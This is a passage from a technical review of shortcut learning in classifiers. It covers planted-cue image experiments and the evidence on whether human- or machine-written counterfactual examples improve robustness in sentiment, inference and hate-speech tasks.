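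Li and colleagues argue against relying on worst-group accuracy because it covers only the pictures in which both cues mislead. In the table, every remedy except CutMix improves worst-group accuracy, even when it makes one of the single gaps much worse.

Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, swaps both backgrounds and objects in the training pictures. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited picture, and another classifier sets each layer's weight for a new picture. They use separate layers because editing one cue can make another stand out more. But when Alavi trained a single network on pictures with both cues swapped at random, the background and object gaps were only 0.5 and 2.1 points, and there was no drop when both cues misled. On this dataset, then, swapping both cues seems to matter more than having separate layers.

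### Four cues, then eight

Alavi planted more cues in a harder task, telling cats from dogs in 32-by-32-pixel images. Every image had a black or white patch in one corner, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each cue agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. A network trained from scratch scored 99.2% on the original test. Alavi then tested it on every image with all 16 combinations of cues, and worst-group accuracy was 0.0%.

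Alavi broke each cue by randomising it in every training image. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.7% with two cues broken and 6.3% with three, then rose to 70.9% with all four. A researcher who stopped at three cues could easily have concluded that such edits hardly work. Breaking all four also lowered original-test accuracy to 73.0%, which is about as well as this network can do from the animals alone. Randomising the cues in only half of the images gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.3%. Retraining only the last layer of the original network gave 19.0%, because the network had never learned to represent the difference between cats and dogs.

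Accuracy fell for many groups as Alavi broke successive cues. When Alavi broke a cue that pointed to the right label while another cue still misled, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. The additive rule correctly predicts the direction of 97.6% of the significant changes. It predicts no change for groups in which no unbroken cue misled, but they lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when Alavi broke the last cue. Some of the animals are hard to recognise at this resolution, and the cues had pointed to the right label.

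In general, the networks had not learned the remaining cues more strongly. Alavi measured how much each cue changed a network's score for the label. For unbroken cues, the average change was 5.3 after training on edited images and 5.5 after ordinary training. The scale of these scores varies between training runs, so small differences mean little. In one of the five runs, however, the network moved to a cue it had previously ignored. Randomising the stripes changed the score by only 0.08 after ordinary training, but by 2.97 after training with the other three cues broken.

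In another experiment, Alavi added four new cues (a second patch, a small symbol, a short stripe and a checkerboard) but broke only the original four. Accuracy on the groups in which only the new cues misled fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Of the 15 such groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. The other four each had only one misleading cue, which the three correct ones could still outweigh. Accuracy on the original test barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.2%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the drop.

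Searching for cues that change a model's answers, a common way to look for shortcuts, also failed with eight cues. It found nothing in three of five runs, while a search for cues that change the score found all eight every time. In the network trained on unedited images, randomising any one cue changed at most 1.3% of the answers, because the other seven usually indicated the same label. A model can therefore give the same answers before and after a label-preserving edit and still rely on the cue that the edit changed.

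### Bird photographs with a watermark

The effects were smaller in a more realistic test with a stronger network. Alavi pasted photographed birds onto photos of land or water and added a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark to some of them. The background matched the bird type in 95% of the training images, and the presence or absence of the watermark matched it in 90%. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photos.

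| Cues broken | Neither misleads | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Breaking the background cue cut accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misled. Worst-group accuracy nevertheless rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and breaking both cues raised it to 98.2%. (Alavi takes the lowest group in each run before averaging, so these figures can be slightly below those in the table.)

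On a test set with the same proportions as the training data, the gains and losses from breaking the background cue would almost cancel out. The model gains 27 points on images where both cues mislead, but these make up only 0.5% of such a test set. It loses 3.8 points on images where only the watermark misleads, which make up 9.5%. Whether this edit is worthwhile on its own therefore depends on how often both cues mislead in practice.

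The shortcuts hurt stronger networks less, but still lowered their accuracy. Across six networks, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 54.7% for the smallest to 85.4% for the largest, an image model trained on captioned photos. With both cues broken, all six scored between 97.1% and 99.4%.

### Wrong edits and edits that change nothing

To simulate false accepts, Alavi replaced the bird in some of the edited images with one of the other type and kept the old label. 5% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background cue was broken, but just from 98.2% to 96.8% when both cues were broken. These results fit the formula from the previous section, which gives tolerances of about 3% and 21% after correcting for unequal classes. With the cats and dogs, accuracy fell more gradually, without a sharp threshold. When all four cues were broken,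 30% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 54.7%.

Alavi's training method made false accepts more harmful. It rewards right answers on the edited images and also penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its edited copy. If the edit has replaced the bird, this penalty teaches the network to ignore birds. With both cues broken and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

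The edits so far were exact, because Alavi had assembled the images from separate layers. Real photos don't come in layers, so Alavi also tried a fully automatic version. Language and image models looked at the network's mistakes and suggested possible shortcuts, an image generator edited the training images, and another model checked the results. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Task | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
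|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background and watermark cues | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Birds, background cue only | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Blond or not, in celebrity photos | 44.8% | 42.8% | Not available |

When Alavi let an image generator repaint whole images, the generator altered the bird or car in at least 75% of them. The checker missed many of these errors, and 39% to 81% of the edits it accepted, depending on the dataset, should have been rejected. Restricting the generator to the area around the object almost eliminated this problem.

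The remaining weakness was that many edits didn't break the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits in Alavi's tests changed the type of background, though not all were meant to. The generator could rarely add or remove a watermark. An edit that leaves the cue in place still has a correct label, so a check for false accepts won't catch it. A separate check has to confirm that the cue has changed.

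### Logic puzzles with cues that nobody planted

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, controlled every word of their puzzles and planted no cues, but the puzzles had shortcuts anyway. Each puzzle gives some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "If smart, evil", and asks whether another adjective follows. The meanings of the adjectives don't matter. Solutions take zero to six steps. The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. BERT can therefore do the task, so any failure after training comes from what it learned.

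Two sampling methods generated 560,000 puzzles each. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The answer-first method marks each adjective as true or false and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any puzzle, so a model that had learned to reason should do well on both sets.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
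|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT was nearly perfect on new puzzles from the method it was trained on, but on some puzzles from the other method it was barely better than guessing. Training on both kinds together didn't solve the problem. That model scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles from the mixture, but only 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed the answer-first method slightly so that answers had more alternative proofs.

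One of the shortcuts is the number of rules. An extra rule can make a claim provable but never unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" in puzzles with many rules. In the rule-first set, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of the puzzles with 80 rules. Like the word "not" in SNLI, the number of rules is relevant to the answer but doesn't determine it.

The researchers removed this cue for puzzles with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the set. They generated ten times as many puzzles and discarded the surplus, so that for each number of rules, half the puzzles had true answers and half had false ones. Each number of rules stayed as common as before, and the training set stayed the same size. Accuracy on six-step answer-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, still far below the 99.0% that BERT reached after training on answer-first puzzles.

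Removing many cues at once is much more expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with a certain combination of features have the same answer, balancing keeps only 2(1 − p) of them. To end up with as many puzzles as before, one has to generate

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. Among rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, about 91% of the answers are "true", so k is about 5.5. If the facts and rules also contain about 2.7 adjectives on average, the share is 97.5% and k is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and k is about 56. Other combinations may need even more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features is infeasible, partly because some are too complex for anyone to think of.

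This calculation applies to balancing by discarding puzzles. An editor could instead take a provable puzzle and replace a fact that every proof needs with an irrelevant one. This would change the answer but keep the number of facts, the number of rules and the average rule length the same, so one edit would balance all three cues. However, every edited puzzle would then be one fact short of a proof, and a model might learn to recognise that pattern.

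### From planted cues to natural data

Shortcuts like those in UrbanCars also occur in natural photos. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts, but none of the carton photos in the validation set do. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation photos, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons without any training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues suggest this is because carton photos on the web often have such watermarks too.

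The gain on cartons is strong evidence of a shortcut, since a watermark that merely obscured the photos would have lowered accuracy on cartons too. But the average probability ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so much of the 26.7-point drop in overall accuracy probably has another cause, such as the watermark covering the object.

The evidence that models switch from one shortcut to another is also weaker for ImageNet than for UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures or backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, which Li and colleagues count as amplifying the watermark shortcut. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photos per class, so six points correspond to three photos. Across all 1,000 classes, the altered backgrounds reduced the accuracy drop caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 25.0 points.

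One reason to expect smaller shifts in some natural datasets is that planted cues are unusually strong. Every cat or dog image contained all four cues, each 95% reliable, whereas even the most predictive words in SNLI are fairly rare, so breaking one word cue would affect fewer items. Alavi also adjusted the strength of the planted cues in advance. The first watermark on the bird photos was fainter, and Alavi made it more visible because the network made little use of it on its own.

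Planted cues are more uniform than natural ones. In UrbanCars, the car and the object always appear in the same places and at the same sizes, so *MiMu* (2025) varies the font, size and position of its watermarks. Networks in that study relied strongly on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. Natural cues may also occur together, as in Li and colleagues' example of ImageNet's volleyball class, which has both a background shortcut and a co-occurring object. Editing one cue can accidentally change the other. When Alavi's image generator repainted the backgrounds in UrbanCars, it often removed or replaced the object as well. In one run, this reduced the object gap to 2.8 points but left a background gap of 12.1.

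Some natural cues are hard to separate from the core feature. In the celebrity photos, gender predicts whether someone is blond, but it is difficult to change a person's apparent gender without altering the hair. Alavi's automatic checks rejected many of these edits because they seemed to have changed the hair colour or the person's identity.

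## Human-written counterfactuals against equal amounts of ordinary data

The cues in natural datasets aren't labeled, so researchers who want to break those cues often let people decide what to edit. Kaushik and colleagues hired online workers to edit film reviews so that positive ones became negative and negative ones became positive. The new reviews had to be coherent, and the workers were told to avoid unnecessary changes.

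Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews, sampled 2,500 of the rest and had two workers revise each one. They inspected every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review, which left 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. Typical edits changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" or put "thriller-drama" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Of the places that at least one of a review's two workers edited, both edited only about a quarter, and only 16% in the longest reviews. So there are usually many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, and each edited copy shows just one.

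For natural language inference, workers started from SNLI pairs. For each pair, they wrote two new premises and two new hypotheses, each time covering both of the other labels. Three other workers checked each label, and about 9% of the data was dropped. The training set had 1,666 seed pairs and 6,664 edited ones. In pilot studies, editing took about five minutes per review and four per sentence. Workers earned 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check, and the project cost $10,778 in total.

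### Sentiment: a large gain, partly from the editors' habits

Kaushik and colleagues compared 1,700 reviews plus their edited copies with 3,400 ordinary reviews. The Bi-LSTM in the table is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, 3,400 ordinary | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| Bi-LSTM, 3,400 mixed | 81.5% | 92.0% |
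| Bi-LSTM, 19,000 ordinary | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT, 3,400 ordinary | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT, 3,400 mixed | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| BERT, 19,000 ordinary | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The mixed data raised the Bi-LSTM's score on edited reviews by 32 points, far more than 19,000 ordinary reviews did. The difference of about one point on the original reviews is too small to interpret with 488 test items.

Oddly, the mixed Bi-LSTM did ten points better on edited reviews than on originals, most likely because edited reviews are easier to classify. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews, while one trained on 1,700 originals scored 80.0% on other originals. When workers made a review positive, they often removed "bad", "worst" and "waste" and added "great", "best" and "amazing". Someone who has to reverse a verdict will probably state the new one plainly. The same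 group of workers also wrote both the training and test edits, so a model could do well by learning their vocabulary.

A model might also learn to recognise edited reviews and treat them differently. The text that editors leave unchanged is still predictive of the original label. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the edited passages from the training reviews, the Bi-LSTM still classified 60.2% of the original test reviews correctly. In an edited review, the unchanged text suggests the wrong label, so a model that recognised the edit could predict the opposite one. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

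How much would that help? If the leftover text is right for 60% of the originals, it is right for 40% of the edited reviews. A model that follows it when a review looks original and reverses it when a review looks edited would be right

0.773 × 0.6 + 0.227 × 0.4 ≈ 55%

of the time. That is only five points better than guessing, so this trick cannot explain much of a score of 92%. With a cue that was right for 80% of the originals, the figure would be 66%. In the inference data, BERT could hardly recognise the edits at all. It scored 64.8% for edited premises and 69.7% for edited hypotheses, and always giving the more common answer scores 66.7%.

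Outside tests avoid both problems because they contain no edited reviews. Each cell below gives the score after training on 3,400 ordinary reviews, then the score after training on 3,400 mixed ones. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier based on word counts.

| Model | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
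| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Compared with training on the same amount of ordinary data, training on human-written counterfactuals improved the Bi-LSTM by 8 to 17 points and BERT by 4 to 5. A fourth model, ELMo, improved by five points on Yelp but only negligibly, if at all, on the other two tests.

For inference, Kaushik and colleagues reported no test on an outside dataset, so it was unclear whether training on edited pairs would help there. Training BERT on 8,300 mixed pairs (ordinary and edited) instead of 8,300 ordinary ones raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with edited premises, but lowered it from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary SNLI pairs. The accuracy of a model given only the hypotheses fell from 60.2% to 44.0% on SNLI, so the edits had weakened the cues in the hypotheses.

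### What an edit costs

Equal numbers may be the wrong comparison if an edit takes less work than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, therefore compared training sets with equal budgets. Their cost ratio, r, is the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one. Suppose each of C seed questions grows into a group of c questions, made up of the seed and c − 1 edits. If a new question costs one unit, the total cost is

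b = (1 + (c − 1) r) × C.

With a budget of 1,500 units and groups of four, a ratio of 0.33 yields about 3,000 questions, and a ratio of 0.6 yields about 2,100. At a ratio of 1, the budget yields 1,500 questions whether they are edited or new, so the two datasets being compared are the same size.

The workers edited yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. They changed up to four words, usually to reverse the answer, and kept editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in its answer. Khashabi and colleagues then trained a large version of RoBERTa on different mixtures of original and edited questions. They tested it on the original BoolQ test, on the expert-edited questions from Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, and on 260 yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset.

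Edited questions were better value than new ones when they cost at most 0.6 times as much. The size of the advantage at that ratio is less clear, because the abstract of *More Bang for Your Buck* gives 9% on the expert-edited questions and 4.5% on MultiRC, but the caption of the plot gives 3% to 5%. When the two cost the same, replacing new questions with edited ones made no difference on two of the three tests.

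Khashabi and colleagues estimate that their edited questions cost 0.33 times as much as new ones. They paid 20 cents per edited question, but the 60 cents for a new one is a guess, because they did not know what BoolQ had cost.

Their appendix also compares training sets of nearly equal size, with about 9,700 questions in the edited set and 9,400 in the original one. Training on the edited set gave higher scores on MultiRC (76.5% against 70.3%) but lower scores on BoolQ (78.6% against 86.1%). It also gave a slightly lower score on the expert-edited questions (69.3% against 71.1%), a difference of only about six of the 339 questions. The lack of a gain there is surprising, since edited training data should help most on a test of small edits. The reason may be that crowd workers and experts make different edits.

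For inference, editing doesn't seem to be faster than writing from scratch. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had professional annotators write three hypotheses for each premise. Some started with empty text boxes and others with copies of the premise to edit. Both methods took three to four minutes per premise, or about a minute per hypothesis, while Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed about four minutes per edited sentence. The workers and tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but it hints that a careful counterfactual can take longer to write than a new inference example.

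### Inference: no advantage at equal size

Huang and colleagues ran the outside test that was missing for inference. They trained RoBERTa on the 1,700 seed pairs, the 8,300 mixed pairs or 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested it on MNLI. To reduce the effect of chance, they drew five samples of ordinary pairs and trained 20 times on each training set.

The mixed pairs did better than the seeds alone but no better than the ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gain over the seeds came from more varied language, so they counted the distinct word sequences in each set to check.

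| Training set | Different words | Two-word sequences | Four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 seeds | 3,500 | 13,000 | 21,500 |
| 8,300 mixed | 4,800 | 21,600 | 42,500 |
| 8,300 ordinary | 6,200 | 30,400 | 60,200 |

The mixed set has five times as many items as the seeds but only twice as many four-word sequences. This fits the results but doesn't prove that variety caused them.

A lack of variety cannot explain the result for negation. One diagnostic test adds "and false is not true" to the end of every MNLI hypothesis, which puts "not" into every item without changing the correct answer. Models trained on the mixed pairs, which add 6,600 edited examples to the seeds, did worse on this test than models trained on the seeds alone.

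*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the equal-size comparison with several models. The table again gives the score with ordinary data first and with mixed data second. SBERT is a smaller model designed to compare sentences.

| Model | Sentiment, average of four outside tests | MNLI, matched part | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.4 → 86.3 | 57.4 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 35.4 |
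| RoBERTa | 87.1 → 87.7 | 70.4 → 70.4 | 52.5 → 45.8 |
| SBERT | 84.1 → 85.1 | 53.9 → 55.9 | 45.2 → 35.1 |

Accuracy on negation drops for all three models, and for two of them it falls close to the 33% expected from guessing. On MNLI, the edits helped the weaker models a little and made no difference for RoBERTa.

Qiu and colleagues think the usual training method is partly to blame. A seed and its edited copy differ in only a few words, so a model can most easily tell them apart by relying heavily on those words and ignoring the rest. They added a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for representing examples with the same label similarly and examples with different labels differently. Most examples with a different label differ from the seed in more than the edited words, so this loss encourages the model to use the whole sentence. They also presented each seed to the model together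 with its edits.

The new method raised RoBERTa's average on the outside inference tests to 66.8%, compared with 64.7% for ordinary data. But ordinary data with paraphrases and a similar loss reached 65.9%, so more than half of the gain may not come from counterfactuals. The evidence for counterfactuals is stronger with BERT, which scored 55.6% with the new method and 52.4% with ordinary data, with or without the extra loss.

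Qiu and colleagues also report that T5 did better when trained on 8,300 mixed pairs than on 20,000 ordinary ones, with the contrastive loss used in both cases. Its average over five outside tests was 3.3 points higher. Nearly all of that gain comes from one artificial test of word overlap, where the lead was 14 points. On the two halves of MNLI, the lead was 1.5 and 0.2 points.

### Edits of a kind the model has not seen

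If edits make a model concentrate on whatever the editors changed, the model should do well on similar edits and poorly on others. Joshi and He tested this by sorting the edited SNLI pairs by type. The types included replacing single words ("swimming" with "running"), only inserting words, replacing a whole phrase, changing a number word, and adding or removing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

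| Trained on | Tested on replaced words | Inserted words | Number words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on replaced or inserted words did best on their own type of edit and worse than the baseline on the other types shown here. Training on replaced phrases carried over better to other types, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them.

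The harm looks smaller in the appendix. The table uses a single sample of SNLI, and when Joshi and He averaged over five samples, training on replaced words beat the baseline on all six types of edit they tested. Training on inserted words still did worse than the baseline on negation, at 57.8% against 66.8%, but that test has only 80 items. When inserted-word edits made up a tenth of a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, the model matched the baseline on negation. So training on one type of edit can hurt a model, but a moderate amount of ordinary data seems to prevent most of the damage.

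Training on one type of edit can also improve accuracy on types the model has never seen. Joshi and He swapped 683 of BoolQ's 9,427 training questions for ones with replaced words. Accuracy rose by 12 points on edits that replaced phrases and by 10 points on edits to number words.

Joshi and He then kept the size of the inference training set at 1,400 and increased the number of edit types in it. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all of them the mixed data beat ordinary data. But this advantage held only below about 2,000 examples, after which the score with edited data levelled off and ordinary data did better. They attribute this to workers making the same kinds of edit repeatedly, while new ordinary examples keep adding new core features.

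With the full set of edits, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, about the same as the 59.7% it scored with ordinary data. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them. Joshi and He suggest that a model with better pre-training can already learn rare features from ordinary examples, so it gains less from the edits.

### How editing strengthened the negation cue

Joshi and He found that the workers' edits had strengthened the link between "not" and contradiction, which counterfactuals should weaken. Most seed hypotheses with a negation were contradictions, and the share was higher among edited hypotheses with a negation.

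The workers had used negation as a quick way to reverse a label. Kaushik and colleagues list "no" among the words that workers most often inserted when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. The same habit had created the negation cue in SNLI.

On the test with the added phrase, RoBERTa got 49.6% with the edited data and 57.5% with ordinary data. The phrase could confuse a model just by being strange, so Joshi and He also tested it on ordinary MNLI items that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. The gap was about the same, with 55.7% for the edited data and 63.3% for ordinary data.

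They found that the edits had also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment, but the consequences are less clear. Models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the misleading items in HANS right. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the edited data raised scores on a different test of word overlap by three to seven points.

Better instructions might prevent the negation problem. When Bowman and colleagues had annotators edit copies of the premise, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. Their annotators received regular feedback that discouraged fixed patterns, and each wrote hypotheses for all three labels. But training on these examples did not prepare models for other language tasks any better than training on hypotheses written from scratch.

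### Sexism and hate speech

Detecting sexism or hate speech is closer to judging sentiment than to inference, because much of the evidence for a label comes from certain words. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced part of the ordinary training data with human-edited examples and kept the total size the same. One edit changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". The scores are for BERT and combine the F1 scores of both classes, with a maximum of 1.

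| Task | Same source, ordinary → mixed | Outside test, ordinary → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

In all three tasks, training on the edits lowered performance on the original test and raised it on the outside test, as one would expect if the models had stopped using some shortcuts. A linear classifier showed the same pattern. Sen and colleagues examined its weights and found that words about films or football had become less important, while emotional words, gendered words and slurs had become more important.

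Gendered words are a doubtful core feature, though. A post has to mention women in some way to be sexist about them, but most posts that mention women are harmless. The sexism data contained only edits from sexist to harmless, and 79% of them changed a gendered word. A model trained on such pairs can learn to treat any mention of women as sexist.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, using outside posts that all contain gendered words. BERT flagged 16% of the harmless posts as sexist after ordinary training and 37% after training with edits. It missed 64% of the sexist posts after ordinary training and 33% with edits. On the test set of 1,046 harmless and 1,178 sexist posts, the edits led to about 220 more false alarms and 365 fewer misses. The model trained with edits makes fewer mistakes overall, but its extra false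 alarms affect people who wrote harmless posts, some of whom may be reporting abuse.

Results for hate speech were mixed. False alarms rose from 36% to 43% on outside posts that mention groups such as immigrants, but fell from 24% to 8% on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors. The model with edits correctly accepted sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the ordinary model had flagged. Sen and colleagues point out that more than half of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, so the model had seen groups mentioned with both love and contempt. In a separate comparison, mixing edits to group names with other kinds of edit led to fewer false alarms than editing the names alone, without lowering the F1 score.

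### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because some still compare the original examples plus human edits with the originals alone. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports that human edits raised accuracy on film reviews from 77.9% to 92.7%, but its baseline used only the original reviews. Its SNLI baseline scored 40.9%, not far above chance, so almost any extra data might have helped. With equal budgets, whether edits beat ordinary data depends on how much more an edit costs than an ordinary example, and for natural language inference that ratio makes it unlikely.

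When the two datasets are the same size, whether counterfactuals help more than ordinary data depends on the task. Editors of film reviews mostly change words like "great" and "worst", which mean the same on Amazon or Twitter. The results also broadly fit Fan and colleagues' explanation that a small edit covers fewer of the core features in an inference item than in a review.

Pre-training also matters, as does how carefully the baseline is tuned. Edits raised BERT's score on Yelp from 85.3% to 89.4% in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, but lowered it from 91.0% to 89.9% in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. The scores with edits are almost the same, while the scores without them differ by nearly six points. The pattern is similar for RoBERTa on MNLI. Both pairs of experiments gave about 70% with edits, but with ordinary data Joshi and He got 73.8% and Qiu and colleagues got 70.4%. The test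 samples and training settings were not identical, so this is only suggestive. Still, much of the dispute seems to be about how well a model can do on ordinary data, and a gain of a few points over one baseline deserves little trust until someone has tuned that baseline properly.

### What has changed since

All these models are old and tiny by 2026 standards. Few researchers have repeated the comparison with large language models. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that training such models on counterfactuals has received limited attention.

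Larger models may need counterfactual examples less. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, scored 91.5% on its ordinary inference test and 90.2% on a stress test. That 1.3-point drop is far smaller than the drops for BERT and RoBERTa on negation after training on a few thousand examples. T5-11B differs from those models in more than size, so the comparison does little to show which difference made it more robust.

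Newer models still rely on shortcuts, however. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from inference items, which should make most of them impossible to judge. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. The researchers also wrote 368 new items to rule out memorisation of MNLI as the explanation. All eight language models they tested kept more of their performance on items in the style of MNLI than on items without its cues.

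Negation also still causes errors, but now from a different source. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that open-weight models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", and traced the bias to pre-training. Switching off a few of the models' attention modules, which pass information between words, largely restored the expected preference. A bias learned from a large part of the web may be much harder to remove by editing examples than the cue that crowd workers put into SNLI, which counterfactual versions of a few thousand pairs were meant to fix.

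## Machine-written counterfactuals

Human editors are slow and repeat the same kinds of edit. Programs and language models are much faster, but it is less clear that their edits are more varied, because they repeat themselves too. A person or a program also still has to decide the correct label for each new text.

### Swapping subject and object

Much of this research uses HANS, a test whose hypotheses reuse the words of their premises. Half of the hypotheses are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The other half are not entailed and come in three kinds. Some rearrange the premise's words ("The judge saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the judge"). Some copy consecutive words from the premise ("The judge near the lawyer slept" does not entail "The lawyer slept"). Others copy a whole clause ("If the judge slept, the lawyer left" does not entail "The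 judge slept").

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that BERT scored 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI. It got almost all the entailed items right, but only about 10%, 1% and 5% of the three kinds of non-entailed items.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suspected that BERT could represent word order but had seen too few training examples in which it mattered. They used a program to swap the subject and object in MNLI sentences and added a few hundred of the results to the training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS items that depend on word order rose from 28% to 73%, and its accuracy on MNLI didn't change. Accuracy also improved on constructions that the program had not produced, which fits their view that BERT could already represent the grammar.

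Adding a few hundred ordinary examples to a training set of nearly 400,000 would hardly have had this effect, so the missing equal-size comparison matters little here. But the researchers knew which weakness they wanted to fix, and a simple rule could target it.

### Choosing the words to change

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier to choose which words to edit. It trains RoBERTa on the original data and measures how strongly a tiny change in each word's internal representation would affect the classifier's score for the correct label. It then replaces the most influential words with blanks, and T5, a model pre-trained to fill in missing text, fills them to suit a different label.

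T5 has to learn to pay attention to the requested label, since the surrounding words often suggest the original wording. For a blanked-out word w, its training loss is therefore

−log P(w | rest of the text, y) − α log(1 − P(w | rest of the text, y′)),

where y is the true label, y′ is a wrong one and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards T5 for restoring the word when it gets the true label. The second penalises it for restoring the same word when it gets a wrong one. Adding this penalty raised the share of generated texts with a flipped label from 42% to 69%. Finally, the classifier reads each new text, and Wen and colleagues keep only those it assigns to the requested label.

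For example, the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" entails the hypothesis "The men riding together". The system changed the premise to "A group of men sitting in a crowded cafe", which contradicts the hypothesis.

The main weakness is that the same classifier, trained on data full of shortcuts, both picks the words and filters the results. Wen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by using only seed examples that it classifies correctly. Its choices still match those of human annotators only moderately, with an F1 score of 0.46. As described earlier, a filter that relies on the same shortcuts will tend to reject the edits that would break them.

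The results are nonetheless good. Wen and colleagues started from 20,000 SNLI pairs, made one altered copy of each, and tested the trained models on MNLI:

| Model | Original pairs only | With synonym replacement | With human edits | With AutoCAD edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.0% | 64.1% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| BERT-large | 69.3% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 75.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
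| RoBERTa-large | 80.1% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 82.3% |

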